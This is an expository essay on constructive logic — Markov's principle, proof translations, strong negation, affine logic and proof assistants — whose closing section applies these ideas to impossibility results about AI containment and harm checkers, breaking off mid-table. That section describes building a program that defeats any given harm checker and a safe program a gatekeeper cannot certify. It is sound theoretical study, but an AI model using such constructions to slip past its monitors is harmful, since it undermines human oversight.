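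Heyting arithmetic obeys Markov's rule even though, as Kreisel showed, it does not prove Markov's principle. To prove the principle, we would have to assume ¬∀n ¬C(n) and derive ∃n C(n), but an assumption, unlike a proof, has no steps to rewrite. According to Moschovakis, most formal systems based on intuitionistic logic obey the rule. Whenever Heyting arithmetic proves ∃n C(n), it also proves C(n) for some specific number n.

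### Replacing absurdity with the conclusion

Harvey Friedman and Albert Dragalin independently found a simple proof of Markov's rule around 1980. It relies on ¬B being short for "B implies ⊥". Intuitionistic logic's only special rule for ⊥ is that everything follows from it. So we can replace ⊥ with another sentence in a finished proof, as long as we repair the steps that use this rule. Friedman and Dragalin replaced ⊥ with the sentence we want to prove, A = ∃n C(n).

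For example, suppose a pump sends 500 pulses into a vessel. The vessel is intact before the first pulse and has burst after the last. Pulse n is catastrophic if the vessel is intact just before it and burst just after it. An engineer proves indirectly that some pulse is catastrophic:

1. Suppose no pulse is catastrophic.
2. The vessel is intact after 0 pulses.
3. If it is intact after n pulses, it is intact after n + 1, because otherwise pulse n + 1 would be catastrophic, which contradicts line 1.
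4. By induction, the vessel is intact after 500 pulses.
5. But it has burst by then, which is a contradiction.

This only proves ¬¬A. Now replace "contradiction" with A, "some pulse is catastrophic", and weaken "the vessel is intact after n pulses" to "the vessel is intact after n pulses, or A":

1. The supposition was "if some pulse is catastrophic, we have a contradiction". It becomes "if some pulse is catastrophic, then some pulse is catastrophic". This is trivially true, so we no longer have to suppose anything.
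2. The vessel is intact after 0 pulses, or A.
3. Suppose the vessel is intact after n pulses, or A. If A holds, we are done. If the vessel is intact, check it after the next pulse. Either it is still intact, or pulse n + 1 is catastrophic and A holds.
4. By induction, the vessel is intact after 500 pulses, or A.
5. It is not intact after 500 pulses, so A.

The second proof has the same steps as the first, but it is direct, so carrying it out produces a catastrophic pulse. Wherever the first proof derives a contradiction from such a pulse, the second gives that pulse as its example.

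*Friedman's A-Translation* (Selinger, 1992) gives the general procedure. In every formula of the proof, we replace ⊥ with A and every other atomic statement P, which in arithmetic is an equation, with "P or A". We leave the words "and", "or", "implies", "every" and "some" unchanged. Adding "or A" keeps the rule that everything follows from ⊥ valid. If we replaced only ⊥, "⊥ implies P" would become "A implies P", which may be false, but A always implies "P or A".

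The procedure turns every proof in Heyting arithmetic into another proof in Heyting arithmetic, because the translated axioms are still provable. For example, "if x = y, then y = x" becomes "if x = y or A, then y = x or A". An instance of induction simply becomes induction for the translated formula. Markov's rule then follows in four lines:

1. Heyting arithmetic proves ¬¬∃n C(n), which is short for (∃n C(n) → ⊥) → ⊥.
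2. So it also proves the translation, (∃n (C(n) ∨ A) → A) → A.
3. It proves ∃n (C(n) ∨ A) → A, because C(n) gives A for any n, and A gives A.
4. So it proves A.

In line 2, we treated C(n) as a single equation. Heyting arithmetic allows this because it proves every statement without quantifiers equivalent to an equation. The same approach would not work for a harm like "request n never gets an answer", which has the form ∀t D(n, t). The translation would turn this into ∀t (D(n, t) ∨ A), and to get A in line 3 we would have to move A outside the scope of ∀t. That step requires the constant domain axiom, which intuitionistic logic does not prove.

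### Classical proofs in arithmetic

If the engineers' proof uses excluded middle, they have to translate it twice. The first translation, due to Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen, puts a double negation in front of every atomic statement, every "or" and every "some". It turns each theorem of Peano arithmetic into a theorem of Heyting arithmetic. The double negations inside the formula are necessary because Glivenko's theorem, which only adds a double negation in front of the whole formula, fails for formulas with quantifiers.

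The first translation turns a classical proof of ∃n C(n) into an intuitionistic proof of ¬¬∃n C(n), which need not give the engineers an example of a catastrophic action. Markov's rule applies to this kind of proof, so the Friedman–Dragalin translation turns it into an intuitionistic proof of ∃n C(n). A classical proof in arithmetic that a testable harm occurs therefore yields the number of a catastrophic action.

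The same argument works if the harm also depends on an input x. Peano arithmetic and Heyting arithmetic prove exactly the same statements of the form

∀x ∃y C(x, y)

where C is testable. Logicians say that Peano arithmetic is conservative over Heyting arithmetic for these statements, which they call Π₂ statements. Grathwohl (2013), in *The Computational Content of Classical Proofs*, attributes the theorem to Kreisel (1958) and adds a consequence for programs: if Peano arithmetic proves that an algorithm halts on every input, so does Heyting arithmetic. Friedman (1998), in *classical over intuitionistic*, a message to a mailing list, gives Gödel the credit and estimates that his own proof is about 0.01% as difficult. According to *Existential witness extraction in classical realizability and via a negative translation* (2011), Friedman extended the result to much stronger theories, up to the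 standard set theory ZF without the axiom of choice. So the engineers can use far more than arithmetic in their proof.

How far they have to search depends on the proof they start from. Kohlenbach (1998), in *Proof Interpretations*, compares several proofs that there are infinitely many primes, which means that for every x there is a prime above x. For x = 10:

- Euclid's proof multiplies the primes up to 10 and adds 1. The result, 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 + 1 = 211, has a prime factor above 10, so there is a prime between 10 and 211.
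- Euler's proof is indirect. If no number up to n had a prime factor above 10, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n could not exceed 10. This is the sum that burst the vessel after 12,367 pulses, so there is a prime between 10 and 12,367.
- A third proof, also indirect, counts the numbers that have no prime factor above 7. It gives 2²ʲ + 1 as a limit, where j is the number of primes up to x. Here j = 4, so there is a prime between 10 and 257.

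The next prime is 11, so all three limits are generous. For large x, the third is much better than the other two. Kohlenbach obtained these limits by reading the proofs carefully, without needing a formal translation, but he mentions more complicated proofs for which logical methods were decisive.

### Adding premises to the proof

The engineers whose main valve burst cannot apply Markov's rule directly, because their argument depends on the observation that the valve burst, which the axioms of arithmetic do not imply. They can add what they know as a premise, but whether they get a specific action depends on the form of that premise.

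Premises of the form "for every n, D(n)", where D is testable, do not prevent the engineers from extracting an action. An example is "no pulse raises the pressure by more than 1 bar", if a calculation can settle this for each pulse. The Friedman–Dragalin translation turns the premise into "for every n, D(n) or A", which follows from the original, so the rewritten proof still works. Kohlenbach points out that adding true premises of this kind to a classical theory does not let it prove any more functions computable. If the premises are false, the engineers may get the wrong action, but they can test it. If it is safe, they know that one of their premises is false.

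"Some run burst the valve" also implies its own translation. Suppose the engineers have proved that every run that bursts the valve contains a catastrophic action. If each action in a run is testable, they can extract a program from their proof that takes the run's log and returns that action, but they can't use it because the log is gone.

The premise "not every action is safe", or ¬¬A, does not imply its own translation, and Selinger gives ¬¬A as his example of such a statement. By lines 2 and 3 of the proof of Markov's rule, the translation of ¬¬A is equivalent to A. So the engineers could use the rewritten proof only if they had already proved A, that some action is catastrophic.

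So it matters whether the engineers have proved "not every action is safe" or only have good reasons to believe it. If a reliable colleague tells them that the actions cannot all be safe, they may be right to believe it. But they have no proof to rewrite, so they would still need Markov's principle.

### Herbrand's theorem

The French logician Jacques Herbrand proved a theorem in 1930 that applies directly to classical proofs. Suppose some axioms are all universal, meaning that each has the form "for every x, …" with no further quantifiers. If they classically imply ∃x C(x), where C has no quantifiers, then there is a finite list of candidates t₁, …, tₖ such that the axioms imply

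C(t₁) ∨ C(t₂) ∨ … ∨ C(tₖ)

Each candidate is a name built from the constants and functions in the axioms and in C. We can extract the list of candidates from the classical proof. If the engineers have a harm test, they can test the candidates one by one, and one of them must be catastrophic.

For example, suppose that for every action x, the controller has an action r(x) that reverses it. The engineers know that, because of a wiring fault, reversing any safe action is catastrophic. A classical proof that some action is catastrophic then uses two cases: either venting is catastrophic, or it is safe and r(venting) is catastrophic. The engineers therefore need at most two tests to find a catastrophic action, one for venting and one for r(venting).

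Without a test, they may have only the list. Kohlenbach gives a well-known example from number theory, the theorem that aᵇ can be rational when a and b are both irrational. Consider √2 to the power of √2. If it is rational, let a and b both be √2. If it is irrational, let a be this number and b be √2, so that aᵇ = √2² = 2. The proof gives two candidate pairs but does not show which one is right. No simple calculation can settle this, because irrationality can't be tested the way harm can in the plant. A much deeper theorem, which Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider proved in 1934, implies that the second pair is right.

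The list can also be very long. Turning a proof with many lemmas into a list of candidates can mean repeatedly copying the lemmas into each other, and the list can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. The translations for arithmetic avoid this growth because they go through the proof step by step and leave its structure mostly intact, but the programs they produce may still take very long to run.

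Herbrand's theorem in this form fails for Peano arithmetic because induction is not a universal axiom. In the vessel example, a proof for three pulses needs no induction and gives a list of three candidates, and for 500 pulses there are 500 candidates. If we only know that the vessel burst after an unspecified number N of pulses, no list of fixed length is enough, and we need induction to prove that one of the pulses was catastrophic. For testable harm, the engineers can use the two translations instead.

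### The action that leaves the least reserve

Neither the translations nor a list of candidates may help with a claim of the form "there is an action such that for all t, …". Let f(n) be the number of litres of coolant left in reserve after action n, as a whole number. Classically, some action leaves the least reserve:

∃n ∀m f(n) ≤ f(m)

*Learning, Realizability and Games in Classical Arithmetic* (2010) gives an inductive proof that starts with any action k. Either no action leaves less than f(k) litres, and k is the action we want, or some action does, and we repeat the argument with that action. The reserve drops by at least one litre each time and cannot go below zero, so we eventually stop. Every step uses excluded middle for a claim about infinitely many actions.

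No general method finds the action, because such a method would decide the halting problem. For any program p, let f(n) be 0 if p halts within n steps and 1 otherwise. The least reserve is then 0 if p halts and 1 if it doesn't. *Knowledge Spaces and the Completeness of Learning Strategies* (2014) explains that we would in general need infinitely many values of f to compute its minimum.

A finite list of candidates doesn't help either. Kohlenbach's example amounts to letting f(n) be 0 if n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, and 1 otherwise. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, f is always 1, so every action leaves the least reserve. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove of any finite list that it contains such an action. It can prove that f is 1 for everything on the list, so if it could also prove that one of those actions leaves the least reserve, it could prove that f is never 0, which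 means that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out.

Kreisel found a way around this in 1951, the no-counterexample interpretation. Imagine a challenger who doubts that any action leaves the least reserve. Whenever we propose an action n, the challenger names a rival action g(n) that is supposed to leave less. To refute the claim, the challenger needs a function g whose rivals always succeed, so that f(g(n)) < f(n) for every n. Kreisel's interpretation asks us to find, for any given g, an action where the rival fails:

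f(n) ≤ f(g(n))

This is testable, because it compares only two numbers. To find n, start with action 0. If the rival g(0) leaves less, propose g(0) next, then g(g(0)), and so on. Suppose f(0) = 3 and the challenger answers as follows:

| Proposed action n | Reserve f(n) | Rival g(n) | Rival's reserve | Does the rival leave less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
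| 4 | 1 | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| 9 | 0 | 12 | 5 | No |

If the first three proposals fail, the fourth must succeed for any g, because the three successful rivals have brought the reserve down from 3 litres to 0, and no rival can leave less than that. In general, each successful rival lowers the reserve by at least one litre, so one of the first f(0) + 1 proposals works. The procedure follows the classical proof, except that we check only the challenger's rival instead of deciding whether any of the infinitely many actions leaves less.

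The resulting action is only guaranteed to leave no more than the rival this particular challenger offers against it, so it may be far from the minimum. If the first rival had left 5 litres, we would have stopped at action 0 with a reserve of 3 litres, although action 9 leaves none.

This can be all the engineers need. Suppose they use the existence of a least reserve to prove that for some n, action n + 1 leaves at least as much as action n. Their proof compares the least reserve with only one other, so we can take g(n) = n + 1. With f(0) = 3, one of the actions 0, 1, 2 and 3 must have the property. In *Computational interpretations of classical reasoning*, Powell (2018) explains the challenger as a placeholder for how a later proof uses the theorem as a lemma.

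Powell's main example is the drinker paradox, the claim that there is an action such that, if it is safe, every action is safe. We first propose action 0. The challenger can object only if action 0 is safe and they can name an unsafe action m. We then propose m instead, and the challenger cannot object again because m is not safe, so we never need more than two proposals.

For more complicated theorems of Peano arithmetic, we may have to change our minds many more times, and correcting one choice can spoil others we had already settled. David Hilbert's school studied a similar procedure of guessing and correcting in the 1920s. According to Powell, several early versions for arithmetic were wrong before Wilhelm Ackermann proved that a corrected one always ends.

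*Conservation theorems on semi-classical arithmetic* extends the theorem about Peano and Heyting arithmetic to statements with more quantifiers. For example, if Peano arithmetic proves that a program leaves some request unanswered forever, then Heyting arithmetic plus excluded middle for Σ₁ statements, such as "this request gets an answer at some point", proves it too. With an oracle for these statements, an engineer could extract the unanswered request from the proof.

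### Existence theorems in Lean and Rocq

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs, and both are also programming languages. But an existence theorem in either one usually does not come with a program that returns the example, even if the proof is constructive.

This is because both systems separate propositions from data. In Lean, "there is an n such that C(n)" is normally a proposition. A program may rely on the proposition being true but may not extract n from its proof. This restriction lets Lean delete all proofs when it compiles a program. Engineers who want the number have to state the theorem as a pair that counts as data and consists of a number n and a proof of C(n).

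A user ran into this difficulty in *termination_by from exists lemma* (Schmaus, 2024), a thread in the Lean community's chat. His program applied a function repeatedly until the result was 0, and he wanted to prove in Lean that it always ends. He had assumed, as a proposition, that some number of repetitions gives 0. Joachim Breitner replied that if the assumption were data instead, the program could take the number from it and count down.

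Lean also has an axiom of choice, which turns a proof that a type has an element into an element of that type. This lets us define "the action that leaves the least reserve" from the classical theorem and prove things about that action. But the axiom gives no way to compute the element, so Lean requires the label `noncomputable` on definitions that use the axiom to produce data. Lean derives the law of excluded middle from the axiom of choice and two axioms about when propositions and functions are equal.

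In Lean, `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists the axioms the theorem depends on. Rocq's equivalent is `Print Assumptions`. If `Classical.choice` does not appear in Lean's list, the proof does not use excluded middle as a general law. The proof may still contain an example even if `Classical.choice` appears, because many automatic proof methods use choice unnecessarily. The list also includes any premises the engineers added as axioms, and in Lean it includes `sorryAx` if the proof has an unfilled gap.

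For a testable property of natural numbers, we can get an example even from a proof that one exists as a proposition. Lean's mathematical library has a function called `Nat.find`, which takes a test for a property C and a proof that some number has C, and returns the smallest such number. It tests 0, 1, 2 and so on. The existence proof is needed only to show that the search ends, so it may use excluded middle. Engineers who have proved that not every action is safe can therefore derive classically that some action is catastrophic, then run `Nat.find` to get its number. However, the test must be a program that can run. If they use the axiom of choice to declare every property testable, Lean accepts the definition but cannot run it.

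A similar search works in Rocq without extra axioms. Forster and colleagues note that if a function returns "true" or "false" for every number, a proof that it returns "true" for some number is enough to obtain such a number as data. Rocq's *Library Stdlib.Arith.Wf_nat* includes a constructive proof that every non-empty set of natural numbers has a least element if there is a test for membership in the set. But Rocq has no built-in law of excluded middle, and its type theory does not prove Markov's principle. Engineers who have only shown that the actions cannot all be safe must therefore find a constructive existence proof or add an axiom before they can start searching.

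An added axiom can also be false. If the engineers declare "not every action is safe" as an axiom in Lean, `Nat.find` accepts the resulting existence proof like any other. If every action is safe, the program will test actions forever.

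## Logics in which refuting "all" produces an instance

The engineers proved that not every action is safe, but they didn't find an unsafe one. This is possible because "not A" only means that A implies a contradiction. Markov's principle keeps that meaning and adds a search for an unsafe action. We can instead change the meaning of "not" so that refuting "every action is safe" requires naming an action and refuting the claim that it is safe.

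The American logician David Nelson proposed such a negation in 1949 and called it constructible falsity. Markov independently had the same idea in 1950 and called it strong negation. Logicians write it ∼A. Below, ¬A keeps its old meaning, and "safe" is again a basic predicate.

### Proofs and refutations side by side

The proof interpretation explains a statement by describing its proofs. For strong negation we also have to describe its refutations. Edgar López-Escobar did this in 1972, and Wansing (2024), in *Constructive Logic is Connexive and Contradictory*, builds on his clauses:

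| Statement | A proof is | A refutation is |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | a proof of A and a proof of B | a refutation of one of them, plus the information which one |
| A or B | a proof of one of them, plus the information which one | a refutation of A and a refutation of B |
| A implies B | a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B | a proof of A and a refutation of B |
| Every x has P | a method that takes any x and returns a proof of P(x) | an object a and a refutation of P(a) |
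| Some x has P | an object a and a proof of P(a) | a method that takes any x and returns a refutation of P(x) |
| ∼A | a refutation of A | a proof of A |

Nelson also required that no statement have both a proof and a refutation. Both quantifier laws now hold in both directions:

- ∼∀x S(x) is equivalent to ∃x ∼S(x).
- ∼∃x C(x) is equivalent to ∀x ∼C(x).

To prove ∼∀x S(x), we have to refute "every action is safe", which takes an action a and a refutation of S(a). That refutation is a proof of ∼S(a), so the same pair proves ∃x ∼S(x). Conversely, any proof of ∃x ∼S(x) contains such a pair, so it also proves ∼∀x S(x). Similarly, ∼∃x C(x) and ∀x ∼C(x) are equivalent because the same method refutes "some action is catastrophic" and proves ∼C(x) for each action x.

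Two strong negations cancel, because swapping proofs and refutations twice changes nothing. Cancelling double negations would bring back excluded middle in intuitionistic logic, but it doesn't here, because a proof of A ∨ ∼A must still contain either a proof or a refutation of A, and nobody has a general way to find one. Pietz (2011) points out in *Not quite Intuitionism* that ∼(A ∧ ∼A) is not a law either, for the same reason. To refute A ∧ ∼A, we would have to refute either A or ∼A, and refuting ∼A means proving A.

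### The two drain pipes again

On Monday, the records at the plant with two drain pipes prove only that the pipes are not both clear. Suppose that finding the left pipe blocked on Tuesday refutes the claim that venting is safe, and finding the right pipe blocked refutes the claim that flushing is safe.

Akama (1999), in *Nelson's Paraconsistent Logics*, gives the rules for Kripke models. A stage forces ∼∀x S(x) if it forces ∼S(d) for some object d that exists at that stage. It forces ∼∃x C(x) if every stage from then on forces ∼C(d) for every object d that exists there.

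- Monday forces neither ∼S(venting) nor ∼S(flushing), because nobody has looked into the pipes. So it forces neither ∼∀x S(x) nor ∃x ∼S(x).
- Each of the two possible Tuesdays forces ∼S(x) for the action whose pipe is blocked, so it forces both ∼∀x S(x) and ∃x ∼S(x).

The model is no longer a counterexample, but on Monday the engineers still can't identify an unsafe action. The law holds because its premise now requires the same evidence as its conclusion, and they don't have that evidence. The records still prove ¬∀x S(x). Nelson's logic can express this formula too, since ¬A can be defined as A → ∼A, as Markov showed. But the step from ¬∀x S(x) to ∃x ∼S(x) fails as before.

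No action in the endless chain of certificates ever fails its inspection, so no stage forces the strong negation ∼∀x S(x). An engineer who asserts ∼∀x S(x) is claiming that a specific action is bad, so a reader cannot mistake an unfinished inspection for a danger.

The list of actions may also grow. Richmond Thomason's models for Nelson's logic kept the domain fixed. Hazen (1980), in *Comments on the Logic of Constructible Falsity (Strong Negation)*, objected that a fixed domain adds the constant domain axiom, which would turn Nelson's arithmetic into classical arithmetic, so he let the domain grow. If the contractor connects a catastrophic flushing line on Tuesday, the Monday stage does not force ∼∀x S(x), because the action that refutes ∀x S(x) does not exist yet.

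### What strong negation costs

The engineers must decide what counts as refuting each basic predicate, such as whether refuting the safety of an action takes a burst valve, a failed inspection or a simulation. With the laws in the table, we can move each ∼ inward until it is directly in front of a basic statement. Niki (2024) notes in *Intuitionistic Views on Connexive Constructible Falsity* that the meaning of ∼A then depends on the meaning of ∼ for basic statements. Nelson's logic adds only that ∼S(x) implies ¬S(x). If the engineers set a strict standard, the safety of many actions will be neither proved nor refuted, as is the case for venting on Monday.

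Deriving an absurdity from a statement no longer refutes it. From the records, we can prove that "both pipes are clear" implies absurdity, and absurdity has a refutation from the start. If we could always turn A → B into ∼B → ∼A, we would have a refutation of "both pipes are clear", which would tell us which pipe is blocked. The records don't contain that information, so contraposition has to fail for the ordinary implication. A proof of A → B turns proofs of A into proofs of B, but it need not turn refutations of B into refutations of A. We can still infer ∼B → ¬A, because A cannot have a proof if B is refuted.

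Equivalent statements are therefore not always interchangeable. Suppose the engineers prove that an action is safe exactly when the control software approves it. If they then refute "the software approves venting", they can conclude ¬S(venting) but not ∼S(venting). To conclude ∼S(venting), they also need a proof that refuting approval refutes safety.

Logicians also disagree about what refutes an implication. Take "if the alarm is on, venting is safe". According to the table, we refute it by proving that the alarm is on and refuting that venting is safe. Niki (2021), in *Improving Strong Negation*, considers this too far from intuitionistic negation, in which ¬(A → B) is equivalent to ¬¬A ∧ ¬B. He proposes ¬¬A ∧ ∼B, so instead of proving that the alarm is on, we need only prove that it cannot stay off forever. Wansing proposes A → ∼B, or "if the alarm is on, venting is unsafe". Intuitionists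 don't face this choice, because they define "not" the same way for every statement.

### Which logic is more constructive?

People often call a logic constructive if it has the existence property and a similar property for "or": whenever it proves "A or B", it proves A or it proves B. Wansing argues that a constructive logic should treat refutations in the same way:

- If it proves ∼(A ∧ B), it proves ∼A or it proves ∼B.
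- If it proves ∼∀x P(x), it proves ∼P(c) for a specific object c.

Wansing credits Nelson with this idea. All four properties hold in N4, a variant of Nelson's logic that goes back to Almukdad and Nelson (1984), in *Constructible falsity and inexact predicates*, and that allows a statement to have both a proof and a refutation. Intuitionistic logic, with ¬ in place of ∼, lacks the two properties about refutations. For example, it proves

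¬∀x (S(x) ∧ ∃y ¬S(y))

because it is impossible that every action is safe while some action is unsafe. But there is no action a for which it proves ¬(S(a) ∧ ∃y ¬S(y)), since a may be safe while another action is not.

Strong negation also has an advantage outside mathematics. In arithmetic, 0 = 1 can serve as the absurdity because everything follows from it. Dummett doubted that there is a similar absurdity for empirical statements. Pietz's candidate is "every sentient being is a cactus", but it is hard to see how we could learn anything about a valve from a proof of that. Dummett suggested explaining an empirical statement by what would verify it and what would falsify it. He expected this to support intuitionistic logic, but Pietz argues that the natural way of carrying it out leads to Nelson's logic.

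Intuitionists can reply that they don't need Nelson's negation. N. N. Vorob'ev showed how to translate Nelson's propositional logic into intuitionistic logic, and the same idea works with quantifiers. The translation moves every ∼ inward and replaces ∼S(x) with a new basic predicate U(x), "x is unsafe". The only extra assumption is that U(x) implies ¬S(x). Then ∼∀x S(x) becomes ∃x U(x), so an engineer who has found an unsafe action can say so in intuitionistic logic. Hazen reports from Nelson's 1949 paper that, in arithmetic, the new negation does not increase what one can express.

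Intuitionists can also question Wansing's standard of constructiveness, because he argues that his own logic, which proves contradictions, is even more constructive than N4. His logic treats A → ∼B as the refutation of A → B. It proves both (A ∧ ∼A) → A and (A ∧ ∼A) → ∼A, and the second formula is equivalent in this logic to the strong negation of the first. The logic does not prove everything, because it lacks the rule that everything follows from a contradiction.

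Vorob'ev wanted to keep both negations as basic. Mathematicians constantly derive absurdities, and he regarded this as a separate procedure from refutation. The engineers' proof about the burst valve derives an absurdity, so they need ¬ to state what it proves.

### Counting how often an argument uses an assumption

Shulman (2018), in *Linear Logic for Constructive Mathematics*, also gives every statement its own refutations, but he keeps contraposition. In his logic, a proof of "A implies B" contains two methods, one that turns proofs of A into proofs of B and one that turns refutations of B into refutations of A. Deriving absurdity from A therefore refutes A. Without a further restriction, every derivation of absurdity from "every action is safe" would produce an unsafe action, so the logic limits how often an argument may use an assumption. In Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic, an argument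 must use each assumption exactly once. Shulman's explanation fits affine logic, where an argument uses each assumption at most once.

The argument about the drain pipes shows the effect of this restriction:

1. Suppose every action is safe. Then venting is safe, so the left pipe is clear.
2. Suppose again that every action is safe. Then flushing is safe, so the right pipe is clear.
3. The records prove that the pipes are not both clear, which is a contradiction.

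This argument uses "every action is safe" twice, once for each action, so it does not refute that assumption in affine logic. Suppose instead that the engineers use the assumption only once, to infer that venting is safe, and then refute that conclusion. By contraposition, they have then refuted "every action is safe", with venting as the unsafe action.

Affine logic has two kinds of "and" to record the difference. They have the same proofs but different refutations:

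- To refute A ⊓ B, we have to refute A or refute B, and say which.
- To refute A ⊠ B, we need a method that turns any proof of A into a refutation of B, and any proof of B into a refutation of A.

On Monday, the engineers can refute S(venting) ⊠ S(flushing), because if they find one pipe clear, they can conclude that the other is blocked. But they cannot refute S(venting) ⊓ S(flushing). "Every" behaves like ⊓, so a refutation of an "every" statement includes an instance where it fails.

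The logic can express the engineers' weaker result even for an infinite list. Let A be "every action is safe". To refute A ⊠ A, we need a method that turns any proof of A into a refutation of A. Since A cannot have both a proof and a refutation, this amounts to showing that A has no proof, which is what ¬A means in ordinary constructive logic.

Shulman argues that constructive mathematicians since Brouwer have worked this way without realizing it. Two pressures are equal if their calculated values agree at every precision. To refute this, we need a precision at which the values differ. This is apartness, which intuitionists usually define as a separate relation because the ordinary negation of equality is too weak. In affine logic, equality and apartness are each other's negations, and a translation turns the affine definition into the two intuitionistic ones. *Compactness in Constructive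 Mathematics via Affine Logic* (Kasaura, 2026) extends the approach to topology and proves a version of the theorem that continuous functions reach a maximum.

The drawback of linear logic is that few people use it. Shulman remarks that constructive mathematicians do not seem to have adopted it, and that its proofs take some getting used to.

### Catching the witness

Herbelin (2010), in *An Intuitionistic Logic that Proves Markov's Principle*, keeps intuitionistic negation and still obtains a witness. His logic proves

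¬¬∃x C(x) → ∃x C(x)

if C contains neither "implies" nor "every". It doesn't require a harm test. It also keeps the existence property.

The program behind the principle uses an exception, a common device in programming for abandoning a computation and returning to an earlier point:

1. The program receives a proof of ¬¬∃x C(x), which turns any refutation of "some action is catastrophic" into a contradiction.
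2. It supplies a fake refutation.
3. To reach a contradiction, the proof has to apply the fake refutation to an action and a proof that this action is catastrophic.
4. The fake refutation then raises an exception, which abandons the rest of the computation and returns that action with its proof.

Herbelin describes this as a direct version of Friedman's translation. The engineers can run their original proof without rewriting it first.

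The ban on "implies" ensures that the returned proof is complete. A proof of an implication is a method, and it could contain the fake refutation without having applied it. If someone used the method later, there would be no computation left to abandon. The ban also rules out "not", which is short for an implication, so the engineers can apply the principle when "catastrophic" is a basic predicate, but not when they want an action that is "not safe".

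An intuitionist may still object that Herbelin's logic makes every basic statement stable, since the principle becomes ¬¬A → A when C does not mention x. The original Monday, when "venting is catastrophic" is not yet established but cannot fail to be, is a counterexample to that stability. The existence property is also limited to proofs without assumptions. If the engineers assume that the actions cannot all be harmless, they can derive ∃x C(x), but the program has no proof of that assumption to run. *Computational Interpretations of Markov's principle* extends the approach from pure logic to arithmetic by adding a restricted form of excluded middle that is equivalent to Markov's principle.

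### A weaker "some"

The cheapest option is to keep intuitionistic logic and write down only what the proof establishes. Engineers who have shown that the actions cannot all be harmless can write

¬∀x ¬C(x)

instead of ∃x C(x). This formula is known as the weak existential. A reader can see from it that the engineers are not offering a specific action.

The Gödel–Gentzen translation interprets the classical "some" in the same way, because ¬¬∃x is equivalent to ¬∀x ¬. When a classical proof in Peano arithmetic shows that some action is catastrophic, an intuitionist can therefore accept the theorem as a weak existential.

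On this reading, even the disputed step becomes trivial. The translation also puts a double negation in front of S(x), so "not every action is safe" becomes ¬∀x ¬¬S(x). "Some action is unsafe" becomes ¬∀x ¬¬¬¬S(x), which is equivalent because four negations reduce to two. But if S is not stable, ¬∀x ¬¬S(x) can be stronger than ¬∀x S(x), as it is in the chain of certificates.

The weak existential is enough for proving negative conclusions. Suppose the plant's licence forbids catastrophic actions, so that any such action would mean that the plant does not comply. The engineers can then argue as follows:

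1. Assume that the plant complies.
2. Then no action is catastrophic, because any catastrophic action would contradict line 1.
3. This contradicts ¬∀x ¬C(x).
4. So the plant does not comply.

A regulator can refuse the licence based on this proof, but an engineer who wants to program the controller to block the catastrophic action still needs to know which action it is.

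## What impossibility proofs about AI safety deliver

Several theorems about AI safety have the form "no program can check every AI system for harm". Many readers conclude that every checker gets some system wrong. This is again the step from "not all" to "some not", since it goes from "the checker is not right about every system" to "there is a system it is wrong about". Some proofs justify the step by showing how to construct such a system, but others prove only the "not all" claim.

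The existence of harmful programs is not at issue. The theorems assume it, since anyone can write one.

### A program that runs its own checker

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input would harm humans. They call this the harming problem. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the result in 2021.

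They assume an operation, HarmHumans, that harms people and takes a finite time. For any program T with input I, the program HaltHarm does the following:

1. Run T on I, isolated from the outside world.
2. Run HarmHumans.

HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I. A program that solved the harming problem would therefore decide whether T halts on I, and Turing proved that no program can do this for every T and I.

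This is a proof of a negation, so intuitionists accept it as it stands. For any particular checker, it shows that the checker is not right about every program. To get a program that the checker misjudges, we have to unroll Turing's proof as well. Let V be a checker that always answers "harmful" or "harmless", rightly or wrongly. Write a program d that does this:

1. Run V on the code of d.
2. If V answers "harmful", stop.
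3. If V answers "harmless", run HarmHumans.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way. Whatever V returns for d is wrong. We can find out which mistake V makes by running V on the code of d, without running d. The output "harmful" is a false alarm, and "harmless" is a missed danger. So for every checker that always returns an answer, the unrolled proof gives a program that the checker misjudges and the kind of error it makes.

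Some checkers run forever on certain programs. If V runs forever on d, then d waits forever for the result and harms nobody. So V fails to give the right answer about d whether or not it halts, and d is still a specific program, but we may not know whether V gives a wrong answer or none at all.

No general method can determine whether a checker wrongly clears d or never answers. Take any program q, and let V be a checker that ignores the program it is supposed to judge, runs q instead, and answers "harmless" if q halts. If q halts, V wrongly clears d, which would harm people if anyone ran it. If q never halts, V never answers, and d is harmless. A method that could always distinguish these two cases would therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

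Knowing more about V can settle the matter. If we have proved that V cannot fail to answer on d, Markov's principle lets us run V and wait for its wrong answer. If we have proved that V never gives a wrong answer, then V never answers on d, and d is harmless.

### The safe program missing from the rulebook

Pérez-Acle uses a checker that never gives a wrong answer. His article on gatekeepers for AI-written programs is a single-author preprint, so its proofs deserve a careful look.

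The gatekeeper has a rulebook of programs it may run. The rulebook comes with a verifier, a program that always halts and checks whether a text is a valid certificate, such as a formal proof, for a program. The rulebook covers a program if a valid certificate for it exists. The rulebook is sound if it covers only safe programs, meaning those that never open the safe. The covered programs form a confirmable set, because we can test all possible certificates in order until we find a valid one.

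Pérez-Acle proves twice that every sound rulebook omits some safe program. His Corollary 3.3 argues that the covered programs form a confirmable set and the safe programs do not, so the two sets cannot be equal. Since the rulebook covers only safe programs, it must omit one. (His proof that the safe programs are not confirmable goes through Post's theorem, and so seems to need Markov's principle, but a direct proof avoids it.)

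The last inference is disputed because the argument has shown only that not every safe program is covered. Markov's principle does not justify concluding that some safe program is omitted. Such a program would never open the safe and would have no valid certificate, and no search can confirm either condition. The claim that one exists has the same logical form as "some request never gets an answer", for which Markov's principle was also too weak.

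His Proposition 3.10 computes an omitted program, q, from the verifier:

1. Go through all possible certificates in order, and test whether each is valid for q.
2. If one is valid, open the safe.

Suppose the rulebook covered q. Then q would find a valid certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would cover an unsafe program, which contradicts its soundness. So q has no valid certificate, its search never ends, and it never opens the safe. Therefore q is safe, but the rulebook does not cover it.

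| | Corollary 3.3 | Proposition 3.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The rulebook is sound | The rulebook is sound |
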